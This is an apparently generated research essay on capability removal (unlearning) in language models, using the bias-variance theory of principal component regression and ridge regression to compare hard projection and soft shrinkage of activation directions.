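# Hard projection and soft shrinkage for removing capabilities from a pretrained model: does the bias-variance tradeoff of principal component regression predict the side effects?

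## The two ways to remove a direction, and why regression might predict the damage

Capability removal means editing a trained AI model so that it loses one ability, such as answering expert questions about dangerous pathogens, and keeps its others. In some methods, an engineer finds the directions in the model's activations that the unwanted ability depends on, then either deletes them (hard projection) or scales them down (soft shrinkage). Both edits can damage abilities the developer wanted to keep, because different abilities often depend on the same directions.

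Statisticians have long faced a similar choice when fitting a linear model to noisy data. They can drop some directions in the data (principal component regression, or PCR) or shrink them all by varying amounts (ridge regression). They know a good deal about the drawbacks of each method, and some of that knowledge may apply to edited models.

### Representations, principal components and readouts

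A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of internal activations, often several thousand numbers long, for each word or piece of a word. This vector is the input's representation at that layer, and it is a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Deleting a direction in this space can affect an ability only if the model stores something along that direction. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a high-level concept corresponds to a line in the space. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts for which researchers have reported such a line. A field of science is much broader than a sentiment, so a method aimed at hazardous biology may have to deal with many directions at once.

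In a real model, further non-linear layers turn the representation into an output. The theory simplifies these layers to a linear map, the readout, which multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. If the readout gives a direction zero weight, deleting that direction doesn't change the output.

Principal components are easiest to see in two dimensions. If a representation has only two numbers, each of several thousand inputs can be plotted as a point. The points might form a long, thin ellipse, tilted so that the two numbers tend to rise together. The covariance matrix describes how much each number varies and how closely the two move together. Its eigenvectors, the principal components, are the axes of the ellipse, and the eigenvalue λ_j is the variance of the points along axis j. For example, the variance might be 9 along the length of the ellipse and 1 across its width.

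### Bias, variance and two kinds of regression

Regression estimates the weights of a readout from a set of inputs and the noisy outputs those weights produced. An estimator is a method for turning such a data set into an estimate of the weights. The estimates would vary across fresh data sets, and the size of that variation is the estimator's variance. Its bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true weights. The expected squared error of the predictions is the variance plus the squared bias, apart from the error due to noise in the outputs, which no method can predict. *A Risk Comparison of Ordinary Least Squares vs Ridge Regression* (Dhillon, Foster and colleagues, 2011) starts from this decomposition.

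Ordinary least squares picks the weights that minimise the squared error on the data at hand. It has no bias if the true relationship is linear, but its variance can be large, especially in directions where the data vary little. The points spread widely along the length of the ellipse but bunch together across its width, so the slope across the width is much harder to estimate. With variances of 9 and 1, the typical error in the estimated slope is three times as large across the width as along the length. A method that adds some bias but reduces variance by more can therefore predict better than least squares.

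PCR and ridge both make this exchange one component at a time, by multiplying the least squares coefficient along component j by a number g_j, the retained fraction. Lu, Goodhill and Hu (2026), in *Optimal spectral shrinkage via Krylov approximation*, call g_j the shrinkage factor. They treat PCR, ridge and gradient descent stopped early as one family whose members differ in how g_j depends on λ_j.

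In PCR, g_j is 1 for every component whose variance exceeds a threshold and 0 for the rest. With a threshold of 2, PCR keeps the long axis in the example unchanged and removes the short one. If the short axis helped to predict the output, removing it causes an error that more data cannot fix. This error is called truncation bias, and it is the known weakness of PCR. *Calibrated Principal Component Regression* (2025) reports simulations in which truncation bias made PCR's error rise steeply in some settings, and a second fitting step with weaker regularisation reduced that error.

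Ridge regression shrinks coefficients without a threshold. It minimises the average squared error plus τ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which scales the coefficient along direction j by g_j = λ_j/(λ_j + τ). With τ = 1, the example keeps 90% of the coefficient along the long axis and 50% along the short one; with τ = 9, it keeps 50% and 10%. *Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) illustrates the method with the same kind of two-dimensional cloud, in which ridge shrinks the low-variance component more than the high-variance one. Ridge never shrinks a component to zero, whereas PCR, according to Penn State's course notes *Principal Components Regression (PCR)*, "either does not shrink a component at all or shrinks it to zero".

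Both rules set g_j from the variance of the inputs alone, without using the output. *Envelope-Guided Regularization for Improved Prediction in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression* (Jacobson and Kwon, 2025) gives a toy example of how this can fail badly. The data have ten components. Nine have equal variance and are useless for prediction. The tenth has a millionth of that variance and carries the whole signal. PCR must either keep all ten, including the estimation noise from the nine useless ones, or drop the tenth and lose the signal. Ridge shrinks the tenth component most, even though it is the only one useful for prediction.

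Jacobson and Kwon think that ridge does less badly than PCR here, but the difference can be tiny. In their set-up, a penalty of 0.1 keeps about 91% of each useless component but only roughly 0.001% of the useful one, so soft shrinkage sometimes has almost the same effect as hard projection.

### Removing a capability from a trained model

Machine unlearning means making a trained model lose something it learned. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), it gained ground as a response to privacy regulation. Most early methods aimed to erase particular records or facts. Removing a capability is a larger job, because the developer wants to remove a whole domain of knowledge but has only a sample of text from it.

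The developer usually works with two datasets, a forget set that represents the capability to remove and a retain set that represents the abilities to keep. A common method, which Dang and colleagues write out, adjusts the model's weights to minimise a weighted sum of two losses. The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss rises if the model gets worse on the retain set or if its representations of that data drift. A side effect is any drop in performance that the removal causes on tasks the developer wants to keep, whether or not the retain set covers them.

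An alternative is to train the model without the harmful data, but for a finished model this means finding that data and repeating the training run. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* that accurate labels are expensive at the scale of a pretraining corpus and that harmful passages often sit inside harmless documents. They cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of its targets with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Filtering with it removed over 8% of the training data. Shilov and colleagues instead propose selective gradient masking, which confines the unwanted knowledge to a reserved part of the network during training.

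Filtering also has a problem that better labels would not fix, because the same knowledge can serve good and bad ends. In the standard example, from biology, a model that can explain how viruses enter cells and how laboratories modify them can help someone develop a vaccine, but some of the same understanding would help someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models refuse biological requests, starts from this overlap, and *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) uses the usual term for such material, dual-use knowledge. According to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), hazardous and benign tasks share vocabulary, syntax and reasoning pathways, so weight changes aimed at the hazardous tasks also degrade benign scientific competence.

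Much of the evidence on these side effects comes from one benchmark and one method, both from Li and colleagues. The benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Because publishing hazardous knowledge would be dangerous, the questions cover its precursors, its components and closely related material instead. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge needed to make a weapon, but a high score does not prove that the model could help someone make one.

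The method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), uses two losses. The forget loss pushes the model's activations on forget-set text, at one chosen layer, towards a fixed random vector with a large norm, which the later layers cannot process properly. The retain loss keeps the activations on retain-set text close to those of the original model. RMU replaces whole activations, so it is neither a projection nor a shrinkage, and the regression formulas describe it only loosely.

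Li and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B, a small open model. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Average accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of academic subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. College biology scores changed little, but virology scores dropped sharply, and so did computer security scores after the removal of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge.

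The retain set explains part of this. It was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so the retain loss did little to protect virology in particular. Li and colleagues had also collected retain sets specific to each subject, but left them out because RMU worked better when the retain data differed clearly from the forget data. When the two were similar, the model tended to relearn what it had just lost. Researchers still use this arrangement. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, takes its forget set from WMDP's papers and documents, keeps Wikitext as the retain set and uses RMU as a baseline.

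### Two reasons for dropping a direction

PCR and hard projection both multiply some components by one and others by zero, but they use different criteria to select them. PCR drops directions with low variance because their coefficients are hard to estimate. Dropping them usually changes the predictions very little, since the inputs hardly differ along those directions. Hard projection, when used to remove a capability, drops a direction because the forget task uses it. That direction may well have the highest variance of all, and other tasks may depend on it.

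In the two-dimensional example, suppose a retained task adds the two components with equal weight, so its output has a variance of 10. PCR would delete the short axis, which removes 1 of the 10, whereas deleting the long axis because a hazardous task relies on it removes 9.

An experiment by Dang and colleagues gives some idea how much the choice of direction matters in a real model. They trained Zephyr-7B to suppress the component of its forget-set representations along one direction, while a retain loss held its Wikitext representations in place. With a random direction, WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 50.2% and MMLU accuracy fell by less than a point. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, so the edit removed little that the model was using.

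Dang and colleagues then chose a direction that tracks whether a statement is true. WMDP accuracy fell to 32.9%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.4% to 52.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, accuracy on questions with a single right answer fell from 39.0% to 26.1%. These figures are only suggestive, because the training altered the model's weights more broadly than a pure deletion would. They fit the worry that a direction that matters to the forget task also matters elsewhere.

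The two operations also have different benefits. PCR adds bias to reduce estimation noise, whereas a developer accepts side effects to remove a capability. It is far from clear that a trained model has any estimation noise left for the edit to reduce.

If the readout is linear and stays fixed, the damage to a retained task depends on how much of each component survives, how much that component varies across the task's inputs and how heavily the readout weights it. Truncation bias in regression depends on the same quantities, so regression might still predict the damage. When retained tasks depend on some of the directions that a removal deletes or scales down, does the bias-variance tradeoff of PCR predict how much damage those tasks will suffer, and whether soft shrinkage will damage them less than hard projection?

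## What is proved about truncation and shrinkage in linear regression

In linear regression, a short formula gives the prediction error for any choice of how much of each principal component to keep. It covers PCR, ridge and the methods between them, so it can be used to work out when dropping a component causes more error than shrinking it.

### The risk of each method

The algebra is easiest for a fixed design, in which the inputs are given and only the noise is random. Each of the n outputs is a true linear function of its input plus independent noise of variance σ². The true function has coefficient β_j along principal component j. The least squares estimate of β_j is unbiased and has variance σ²/(nλ_j).

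Multiplying the estimate by g_j multiplies its variance by g_j² and moves its average from β_j to g_jβ_j, a bias of size (1 − g_j)β_j. A wrong coefficient affects predictions more if the inputs vary a lot along that component, so each squared error counts λ_j times. In the variance term, this λ_j cancels the one in the denominator. The sum over components is the risk, meaning the expected squared prediction error apart from the noise in the outputs:

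risk = (σ²/n) Σ g_j² + Σ (1 − g_j)² λ_j β_j²

The first sum is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Dhillon and colleagues work out both for ridge and for PCR. With g_j = λ_j/(λ_j + τ), the formula becomes

ridge risk = (σ²/n) Σ (λ_j/(λ_j + τ))² + Σ β_j² λ_j/(1 + λ_j/τ)²

For PCR, which keeps the components with λ_j ≥ τ, it becomes

PCR risk = (σ²/n) × (number of components kept) + Σ λ_j β_j², summed over the components dropped

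PCR's risk increases by σ²/n for each component it keeps, whether or not that component helps prediction, and by λ_jβ_j² for each component it drops, which is the amount of the output's variance that came from that component. The amounts for the dropped components sum to the squared truncation bias.

Suppose three components have variances 4, 1 and 0.25, σ²/n is 0.5 and τ is 1. Ridge keeps 80%, 50% and 20% of the three coefficients, while PCR leaves the first two unchanged and drops the third. If all three true coefficients equal 1, ridge has a variance of 0.465 and a squared bias of 0.57, for a total of 1.035. PCR has a variance of 1 and a squared bias of 0.25, for a total of 1.25.

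The comparison depends on which components contain the signal. The table adds two cases, one with all the signal in the component that PCR drops and one with all of it in the strongest component. The last two columns show the lowest risk each method can reach if τ can be chosen freely.

| True coefficients | Ridge, τ = 1 | PCR, τ = 1 | Ridge, best τ | PCR, best τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.035 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
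| (0, 0, 2) | 1.105 | 2.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| (3, 0, 0) | 1.905 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.50 |

In the second row, ridge looks much safer than PCR at τ = 1, but most of that advantage disappears when τ can be chosen freely. PCR can keep the third component only by also keeping two useless ones, for a total error of 1.5, so its error is lowest when it drops every component and predicts zero. Ridge's error is lowest with a penalty so heavy that it also predicts almost zero.

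The ideal retained fraction for each component follows from minimising its own term in the risk:

g_j = λ_jβ_j²/(λ_jβ_j² + σ²/n)

This depends on the strength of the signal along the component, λ_jβ_j², which nobody knows before fitting the model. PCR and ridge use λ_j alone as a stand-in. Vasilaky and Vasilaky (2026) point out in *Spectral Regularization Beyond Ridge Regression* that ridge gives the ideal fractions if all the coefficients have the same size. The coefficients in the first row of the table do, so no other choice of fractions could beat ridge's 0.94 there.

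### PCR is never much worse than ridge

Ridge has the lower risk in the first two rows, but Dhillon and colleagues proved that, at the same τ, PCR's risk is at most four times ridge's, whatever the variances, coefficients and noise.

The proof compares the two risks one component at a time. If λ_j ≥ τ, PCR keeps the component and its term is σ²/n. Ridge's term is at least its variance part, (σ²/n)(λ_j/(λ_j + τ))², so the ratio of PCR's term to ridge's is at most (1 + τ/λ_j)², which is at most 4 because τ/λ_j ≤ 1. If λ_j < τ, PCR drops the component and its term is λ_jβ_j². Ridge's term is at least its bias part, λ_jβ_j²/(1 + λ_j/τ)², so the ratio is at most (1 + λ_j/τ)², which is less than 4. Since each PCR term is at most four times the matching ridge term, PCR's total risk is at most four times ridge's.

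PCR in effect rounds each of ridge's retained fractions to 0 or 1, with the boundary at one half. Rounding up at most doubles the retained fraction, and rounding down at most doubles the lost fraction. The risk depends on the squares of these fractions, so PCR's risk is at most four times ridge's. The ratio is exactly four if every component has variance τ and there is no signal.

The theorem holds because ridge removes more than half of every coefficient that PCR drops, so it doesn't show that truncation is harmless. In Jacobson and Kwon's toy example, ridge removes nearly all of the useful coefficient.

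There is no such limit on how much worse ridge can do than PCR, as Dhillon and colleagues show with a family of problems. In one of these problems, σ²/n is 1, one component has variance 10 and a true coefficient of 11, and a thousand others have variance 1 and no signal. PCR with a cut-off between 1 and 10 keeps only the useful component and has a risk of 1. With ridge, a heavy penalty suppresses the noise from the thousand useless components but also shrinks the one large coefficient. The best penalty, about 3, gives a risk of about 127.

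Dhillon and colleagues also computed the ratio on synthetic data and on two real datasets, using a least squares fit to all the observations in place of the unknown truth. PCR's risk was never more than four times ridge's and was often lower than ridge's.

In practice, the inputs are a random sample, and the model has to predict outputs for new ones. The components estimated from the sample then differ from those of the population, so the argument by components no longer holds. Kim, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for this harder setting in *Principal Component Regression Dominates All Monotone Spectral Filters for Linear Regression*. Their result covers every method whose retained fraction lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as the variance rises, including ridge and gradient descent stopped early. With the best cut-off, PCR's risk is at most a constant times that of any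 such method, provided that the signal isn't too strong relative to the noise and the inputs satisfy some technical conditions.

Kim and colleagues also found problems on which PCR's risk is smaller, by a factor of order √n, than that of methods that raise the retained fraction gradually. PCR does better because it sets the coefficients of the low-variance components to exactly zero, so they contribute no variance. A gradual method retains a little noise from each of these components, and there can be very many of them.

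Gradient descent falls between PCR and ridge. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved that when its stopping time is matched to ridge's penalty, its risk is always at most a constant factor times ridge's, and on some problems it is smaller by a power of n. Ignoring constant factors, then, PCR comes first, gradient descent second and ridge last. Constant factors can change this order, as in the first row of the table, where PCR's best risk is a third higher than ridge's.

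### Signals that ridge handles badly

Ridge does poorly when the signal lies in the strongest components, because it shrinks every component. It removes a fraction τ/(λ_j + τ) of each coefficient, so even a component with variance 100τ loses about 1%. Lowering τ reduces this loss but keeps more noise from the weak components.

Dicker, Foster and Hsu (2016), in *Kernel ridge vs. principal component regression*, measure the weakness with the qualification, which is the largest exponent ξ for which the lost fraction, multiplied by λ^ξ, stays below τ^ξ at every variance λ. For ridge with ξ = 1, the product is λτ/(λ + τ), which is always less than τ. With a larger ξ, the product exceeds τ^ξ once λ is big enough, so ridge has a qualification of 1. PCR loses nothing above the cut-off and everything below it, where λ^ξ is less than τ^ξ, so every exponent works and its qualification is infinite.

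Ridge's error can shrink more slowly than PCR's as data accumulate when the true function is smooth, meaning that its signal falls off quickly from the leading components to the later ones. Dicker and colleagues study this in kernel regression, which applies the same formulas to a long or infinite list of features computed from each input. The smoother the function, the faster a good method's error should shrink. PCR achieves the best possible rate for each degree of smoothness, but ridge's rate stops improving beyond a certain smoothness, an effect called saturation.

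For example, suppose the variances fall off as 1/j². On the smoothest signals for which ridge is still optimal, the error shrinks as n^(−4/5). If a signal is smooth enough to allow n^(−10/11), PCR attains this faster rate but ridge doesn't. With a million data points, the two rates differ by a factor of about 4.5, ignoring constants. In the extreme case, where the signal lies entirely in a fixed number of leading components, PCR's error shrinks as 1/n.

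Dicker and colleagues simulated a case of this kind. The function to be learned equals 1 at the five points that occur most often in the data and 0 at the other 8,187. Because those five points are the most frequent, they correspond to the five leading components. With each method tuned on separate data, ridge had a mean squared error of 0.0034 and PCR had 0.0003. Ridge's estimate was non-zero over much of the range, whereas PCR's was zero almost everywhere, like the true function.

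The gap nearly vanished on real data, where the task was to recognise splice sites in genetic sequences. Ridge's test error was about 3% lower than PCR's with one kernel and 2% higher with the other two. Most of PCR's tenfold advantage in the simulation depends on the idealised assumption that the signal is confined to five components.

### When the test inputs vary in different directions

So far the new inputs have come from the same distribution as the old ones. If they don't, the variance along a component when the model is in use may differ from its variance in the training data. Suppose the components keep their directions but component j has variance λ'_j at test time. The coefficient errors are the same as before, but each squared error now counts λ'_j times instead of λ_j times:

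risk = Σ λ'_j [σ²g_j²/(nλ_j) + (1 − g_j)²β_j²]

The noise term contains the ratio λ'_j/λ_j, so the poorly estimated coefficient of a component that barely varied in training adds little prediction error unless later inputs vary more along that component.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) analyse an extreme version of this in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*. In training, with n data points, a few major directions have variance 1 and about √n minor directions have variance of about 1/√n. At test time every direction has variance 1. They prove that ridge's excess error is then at least of order 1/√n, whatever the penalty. If the signal lies in the major directions, PCR's excess error is of order 1/n, the usual rate for a regression with a few variables. At a million data points, ignoring constants, these rates are one in a thousand for ridge and one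 in a million for PCR.

A rough calculation with the formula gives the same rate for ridge. For a penalty τ well above 1/√n, ridge keeps a fraction of about 1/(τ√n) of each minor coefficient. The noise from all √n minor directions adds up to about σ²/(nτ²), while the bias in the major directions is about τ² times the squared signal. The two balance when τ is about n^(−1/4), and both are then of order 1/√n. PCR avoids the problem by giving the minor directions coefficients of almost zero, so it makes little difference how much the new inputs vary along them.

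PCR's result depends on two conditions. The variances of the major and minor directions must be clearly separated, because otherwise the data can't be used to tell them apart. The signal must also lie mainly in the major directions, because otherwise a change in the inputs can greatly increase truncation's risk. In the three-component example with τ = 1, if the signal is in the third component, raising that component's test variance from 0.25 to 4 increases PCR's risk from 2 to 17 and ridge's from 1.1 to 11. If the signal is in the first component, as in the last row of the table, the same change leaves PCR's risk at 1.0 and raises ridge's from 1.9 to 2.2.

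### Signal in the low-variance components

Green and Romanov (2024), in *The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression*, recount an old dispute over whether low-variance components carry much signal in practice. Several early writers recommended dropping these components because they thought them unlikely to matter. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey defended the practice by remarking that nature can be "tricky, but not downright mean". Ian Jolliffe disagreed in an influential 1982 note, which gave real examples in which low-variance components were important for prediction.

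Green and Romanov study data with about as many variables as observations, where the components estimated from the sample can differ greatly from the true ones. The leading true component may explain the output completely while the leading estimated component explains none of it. Even when a few leading true components carry all the signal, the best number of estimated components to keep may be a handful, all of them, or some fraction in between, depending on the amount of data and the noise.

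Zhao (2026), in *De-floored Principal Component Regression*, shows that the components PCR keeps can also lose signal. When there are far more weak directions than observations, together they add nearly the same amount, a, to every estimated variance. PCR computes each coefficient by dividing by the estimated variance, so a component with a variance of s in the sample gets s/(s + a) of its true coefficient. If a is as large as s, PCR loses half the signal, although it nominally keeps all of it. Keeping more or fewer components doesn't help. To correct the loss, Zhao estimates a from the discarded components and subtracts it before dividing.

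*Calibrated Principal Component Regression* proposes a method for reducing truncation bias. The method splits the data in half, runs PCR on one half, and then refits all the coefficients on the other half with a ridge penalty that shrinks them towards the PCR solution instead of zero. It then swaps the halves, repeats the procedure, and averages the two results. The split matters because PCR may fit its half perfectly, including the noise, and leave no error there for the second step to correct. If nearly all the signal lies in the retained components, the best penalty is large and the PCR solution hardly changes. If much of the signal lies outside them, the best penalty is small and the second step can restore the missing coefficients.

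The calibrated method had a lower error than PCR on all five standard datasets tested. On the one about chemical toxicity to aquatic life, its root-mean-square error was 0.65, against 3.99 for PCR. But ordinary ridge reached 0.66 on the same data and came within 0.02 of the calibrated method on four of the five datasets. In these cases, plain shrinkage would have avoided most of the added error from truncation.

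PCR's squared error on the toxicity data was more than thirty times ridge's, far above the factor of four in the theorem of Dhillon and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed design and a correct linear model and compares the methods at the same τ. On real data the true function may not be linear, and cross-validation can pick a poor number of components.

Another experiment used the internal features of a neural network, so it is closer to editing representations. Classifiers learned to name the object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches from fewer than 500 labelled images, a fifth of them deliberately mislabelled. PCR with eight components, out of several hundred or more, was between one and four percentage points less accurate than a classifier that used every feature, so those eight held most but not all of the information the task needed.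 With the calibration step added, PCR was about three points more accurate than that classifier.

### Filters between the two extremes

Many curves lie between PCR's sudden jump and ridge's slow rise. Vasilaky and Vasilaky study a family in which the lost fraction is ridge's lost fraction raised to a power η, so η = 1 gives ridge. As η and the penalty increase together, the curve gets steeper and the retained fraction approaches 1 − exp(−λ_j/κ), where κ sets the scale. With κ = 1, this limit keeps 98%, 63% and 22% of the three coefficients in the running example, while ridge with τ = 1 keeps 80%, 50% and 20%. The limit therefore removes much less of the strong component than ridge does, but almost as much of the weak one.

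Vasilaky and Vasilaky start from ridge with its best penalty and ask which small change in η would lower the error in the coefficients. A steeper curve lowers this error if the squared coefficients grow with the variance of their components, and a gentler curve lowers it if they shrink as that variance grows. Ridge with its best penalty is therefore almost never the best member of the family, since only an exact coincidence would leave neither change helpful.

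The gains over ridge vary widely. On a standard inverse problem, recovering a smooth function from blurred measurements, the steepest curve reduced the error by about 32% compared with the best ridge. In simulated tomography it reduced the error by 30% to 40% for a smooth image but only 1% to 3% for one with sharp edges. House-price prediction showed no gain, with errors of 0.1415 for the wider family and 0.1413 for ridge. When Vasilaky and Vasilaky replaced the true coefficients in the house-price data with ones confined to the 29 leading components, the gain was 39%. In four other versions that also had signal in the weaker components, the gain was zero.

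The way a model is trained can produce other curves. *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting* (Jolakoski, 2026) considers a continuous version of gradient descent that repeatedly restarts from zero. If the gaps between restarts follow an exponential distribution, the average position is exactly the ridge solution. Restarts at regular intervals give a different curve, and of the restart rules the paper analyzes, only the exponential one reproduces ridge at every variance.

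The result of Kim and colleagues applies to all these intermediate curves, since their retained fractions rise with the variance. In regression, then, the hard truncation of PCR can be worse than any of them by at most a constant factor. A well-chosen soft method can still do noticeably better, since the bound allows gains of 30% or 40%.

### Noise and the ranking by variance

All these comparisons assume that the coefficients come from noisy data. Without noise, the first sum in the risk formula would vanish, leaving only the bias. The best cut-off and the best penalty would be zero, because removing anything could only make the predictions worse. PCR's large advantages, in the example with a thousand useless components and in the covariate-shift result, come from excluding noise that remains in the ridge estimate.

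The proofs of the factor of four and of the result by Kim and colleagues also rely on ranking components by variance. Neither covers the case where a developer reverses that order, deleting a high-variance direction to remove a capability and keeping lower-variance ones.

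## What the tradeoff becomes when the aim is to remove a capability

The risk formula for regression doesn't apply directly to capability removal, because the readouts already exist and the developer wants one of them to stop working. A similar formula describes the result. The derivation here is original, although engineers in speech processing and image generation have solved closely related problems.

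### Side effects and surviving capability

Take a retained task whose readout puts weight w_j on component j of the representation. The edit multiplies that component by g_j, and the readout stays frozen, meaning that nobody retrains it afterwards. The output then loses (1 − g_j)w_j times the component. If the components have mean zero and are uncorrelated across the task's inputs, the mean squared change in the output is

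side effect = Σ a_j(1 − g_j)²

Here a_j, the retained task's energy along direction j, is w_j² times the variance of component j on that task's inputs. It is the part of the output's variance that comes from direction j.

The harmful task has its own inputs and its own readout, and b_j is its energy along direction j. The edit multiplies the harmful output from that direction by g_j, which leaves

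surviving capability = Σ b_j g_j²

The side effect has the same form as the squared bias in regression, with a_j in place of λ_jβ_j², so deleting direction j adds a_j to the side effect. There is no estimation variance, because nobody re-estimates the readouts. The reason to remove directions is now to reduce the surviving capability rather than the variance.

This substitution changes which directions are worth dropping. Every component that PCR keeps adds the same variance, σ²/n. In removal, keeping direction j leaves b_j of the harmful capability, and b_j might be zero for one direction and very large for the next.

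The developer has to decide how much damage to accept for a given reduction in the capability. If κ is the number of units of side effect worth accepting to remove one unit of capability, the quantity to minimise is

total cost = Σ a_j(1 − g_j)² + κ Σ b_j g_j²

Each direction contributes its own pair of terms, so the developer can choose each g_j separately. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g_j = a_j/(a_j + κb_j)

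Dividing the top and bottom by b_j turns this into ridge's formula, λ_j/(λ_j + τ), with the ratio a_j/b_j in place of the variance and κ in place of the penalty. The best soft edit therefore shrinks a direction less when the retained task uses it more relative to the harmful task. The direction's total variance does not itself affect the amount of shrinkage.

The same sum appears in *Risk-Calibrated Proposal Transport for Finite-Particle Diffusion Steering* (2026), a paper on steering diffusion models, which many image generators use. In that paper, the two quantities are the true signal along each direction and the noise in an estimate of that signal, so the best factor matches the ideal retained fraction in regression. In capability removal, κb_j takes the place of the noise.

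The steering paper also gives a small example of the problem with using one factor for every direction. One direction has a signal of 1 and no noise, and the other has noise L and no signal. Separate factors can keep the first direction whole and delete the second, which leaves no error. The best single factor leaves an error of L/(1 + L), which is close to the error from losing the entire signal when L is large. A developer who scaled down a whole representation evenly would face the same problem.

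### Hard removal costs at most twice as much

A hard rule either drops or keeps each direction. Dropping direction j gives a loss of a_j and keeping it gives a loss of κb_j, so the best hard rule drops the direction whenever a_j is less than κb_j.

Putting the best soft fraction into the cost formula gives a_jκb_j/(a_j + κb_j) for the same direction. The ratio of the hard cost to the soft cost is then

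1 + (smaller of a_j and κb_j)/(larger of a_j and κb_j)

In every direction, the loss under the best hard rule is at most twice the loss under the best soft one, so the same bound holds for the total. The ratio reaches 2 when a_j equals κb_j, meaning the direction is as valuable to the retained task as it is dangerous. If a_j is a hundred times κb_j, or the reverse, the loss is only 1% higher under hard removal.

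The best hard rule rounds the soft fractions at one half, just as PCR rounds ridge's fractions. *Principal Component Projection Without Principal Component Analysis* (Frostig, Musco and colleagues, 2016) uses the same rounding to turn ridge into an exact projection onto the leading components. The bound here is a factor of 2, compared with 4 in the theorem of Dhillon and colleagues, because both removal rules can use a_j and b_j, whereas the fractions in PCR and ridge can't depend on the true coefficients, which are unknown.

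The bound covers the combined cost at a given κ. It doesn't cover side effects at a given level of surviving capability, where the gap between hard and soft edits can be much wider. Suppose both tasks depend on a single direction, with a = b = 1, and the developer needs to reduce the capability to 0.81. A soft edit with g = 0.9 does this with a side effect of 0.01. A hard edit has to delete the direction, which removes the capability entirely and causes a side effect of 1.

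### An example with three directions

Suppose the retained task has energies of 9, 2 and 0.1 along three directions, and the harmful task has energies of 1, 1 and 4. The retained task depends mostly on the first direction and the harmful task mostly on the third, but both depend to some extent on all three. Before any edit, the capability is 6 and the side effect is 0.

| Edit | Fractions kept | Side effect | Surviving capability |
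|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, κ = 1 | 0.90, 0.67, 0.02 | 0.41 | 1.26 |
| Soft, κ = 1.5 | 0.86, 0.57, 0.02 | 0.65 | 1.06 |
| Soft, κ = 10 | 0.47, 0.17, 0.002 | 3.98 | 0.25 |
| Hard, drop the third | 1, 1, 0 | 0.10 | 2 |
| Hard, drop the last two | 1, 0, 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| Hard, drop all three | 0, 0, 0 | 11.10 | 0 |

Dropping the third direction removes two-thirds of the capability but less than 1% of the retained task's energy. Soft removal can barely improve on this, since reducing the capability to 2 takes 0.07 from the retained task instead of 0.10.

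The two methods give different results when the developer wants to remove more of the capability. The next hard step deletes the second direction, which lowers the capability to 1 and raises the side effect to 2.1. A soft edit with κ = 1.7 reaches the same capability with a side effect of 0.75, because it removes a little of the first direction and about half of the second.

At κ = 1, the total is 1.66 for the soft edit and 2.1 for the best hard edit, a ratio of 1.26. At κ = 10, the totals are 6.5 and 11.1, and the ratio rises to 1.71. The first direction now has a_j = 9 and κb_j = 10, which is nearly the worst case for a keep-or-drop rule.

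Soft shrinkage cannot remove a capability completely, because some of it survives as long as g_j is above zero in any direction that the harmful task uses. A developer who requires complete removal must delete every such direction. The side effect is that the retained task loses all its energy along those directions, which here is all the energy it has.

The advantage of soft removal also shrinks as the amount of harmful energy allowed to remain approaches zero. Suppose the two tasks share a large number of directions in the same proportions. To leave a quarter of the harmful energy, a soft edit halves every component, which gives the retained task a squared error equal to a quarter of its original energy. A hard edit has to delete directions that carry three-quarters of the energy, so the error is three-quarters. If only 1% of the harmful energy may remain, the error is 81% for the soft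 edit and 99% for the hard edit.

### The matrix form and the negated conceptor

So far each component has been uncorrelated with the others on both tasks' data, which real activations rarely are. The general version uses two matrices. Σ_R is the second-moment matrix of the retain set, the average of xxᵀ over its representations x, and Σ_F is the same for the forget set. The edit replaces x with Mx. Suppose that the developer wants to keep the retained representations close to where they were and make the forget-set representations small, so that the quantity to minimise is the average of ‖x − Mx‖² on the retain set plus κ times the average of ‖Mx‖² on the forget set. Setting the derivative to zero gives M(Σ_R + κΣ_F) = Σ_R, or

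M = Σ_R(Σ_R + κΣ_F)⁻¹

This M is also the best choice for any frozen linear readout that both tasks share. If Σ_R and Σ_F are diagonal, M multiplies component j by r_j / (r_j + κf_j), where r_j and f_j are the component's variances on the retain and forget sets. The readout weights cancel because they multiply a_j and b_j by the same factor.

Two matrices like these usually can't both be made diagonal with perpendicular axes, but they can with axes that aren't perpendicular. The factor-of-two bound therefore still holds, as long as the hard rule is also allowed to delete directions that aren't perpendicular to each other.

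Speech engineers use a filter of this form to extract a voice from several microphones in a noisy room. *Rank-1 Constrained Multichannel Wiener Filter for Speech Recognition in Noisy Environments* (2017) describes it as minimising speech distortion plus a weight μ times the remaining noise. The solution is one row of M, with speech as the retained data and noise as the forget data. Raising μ removes more noise but distorts the speech more.

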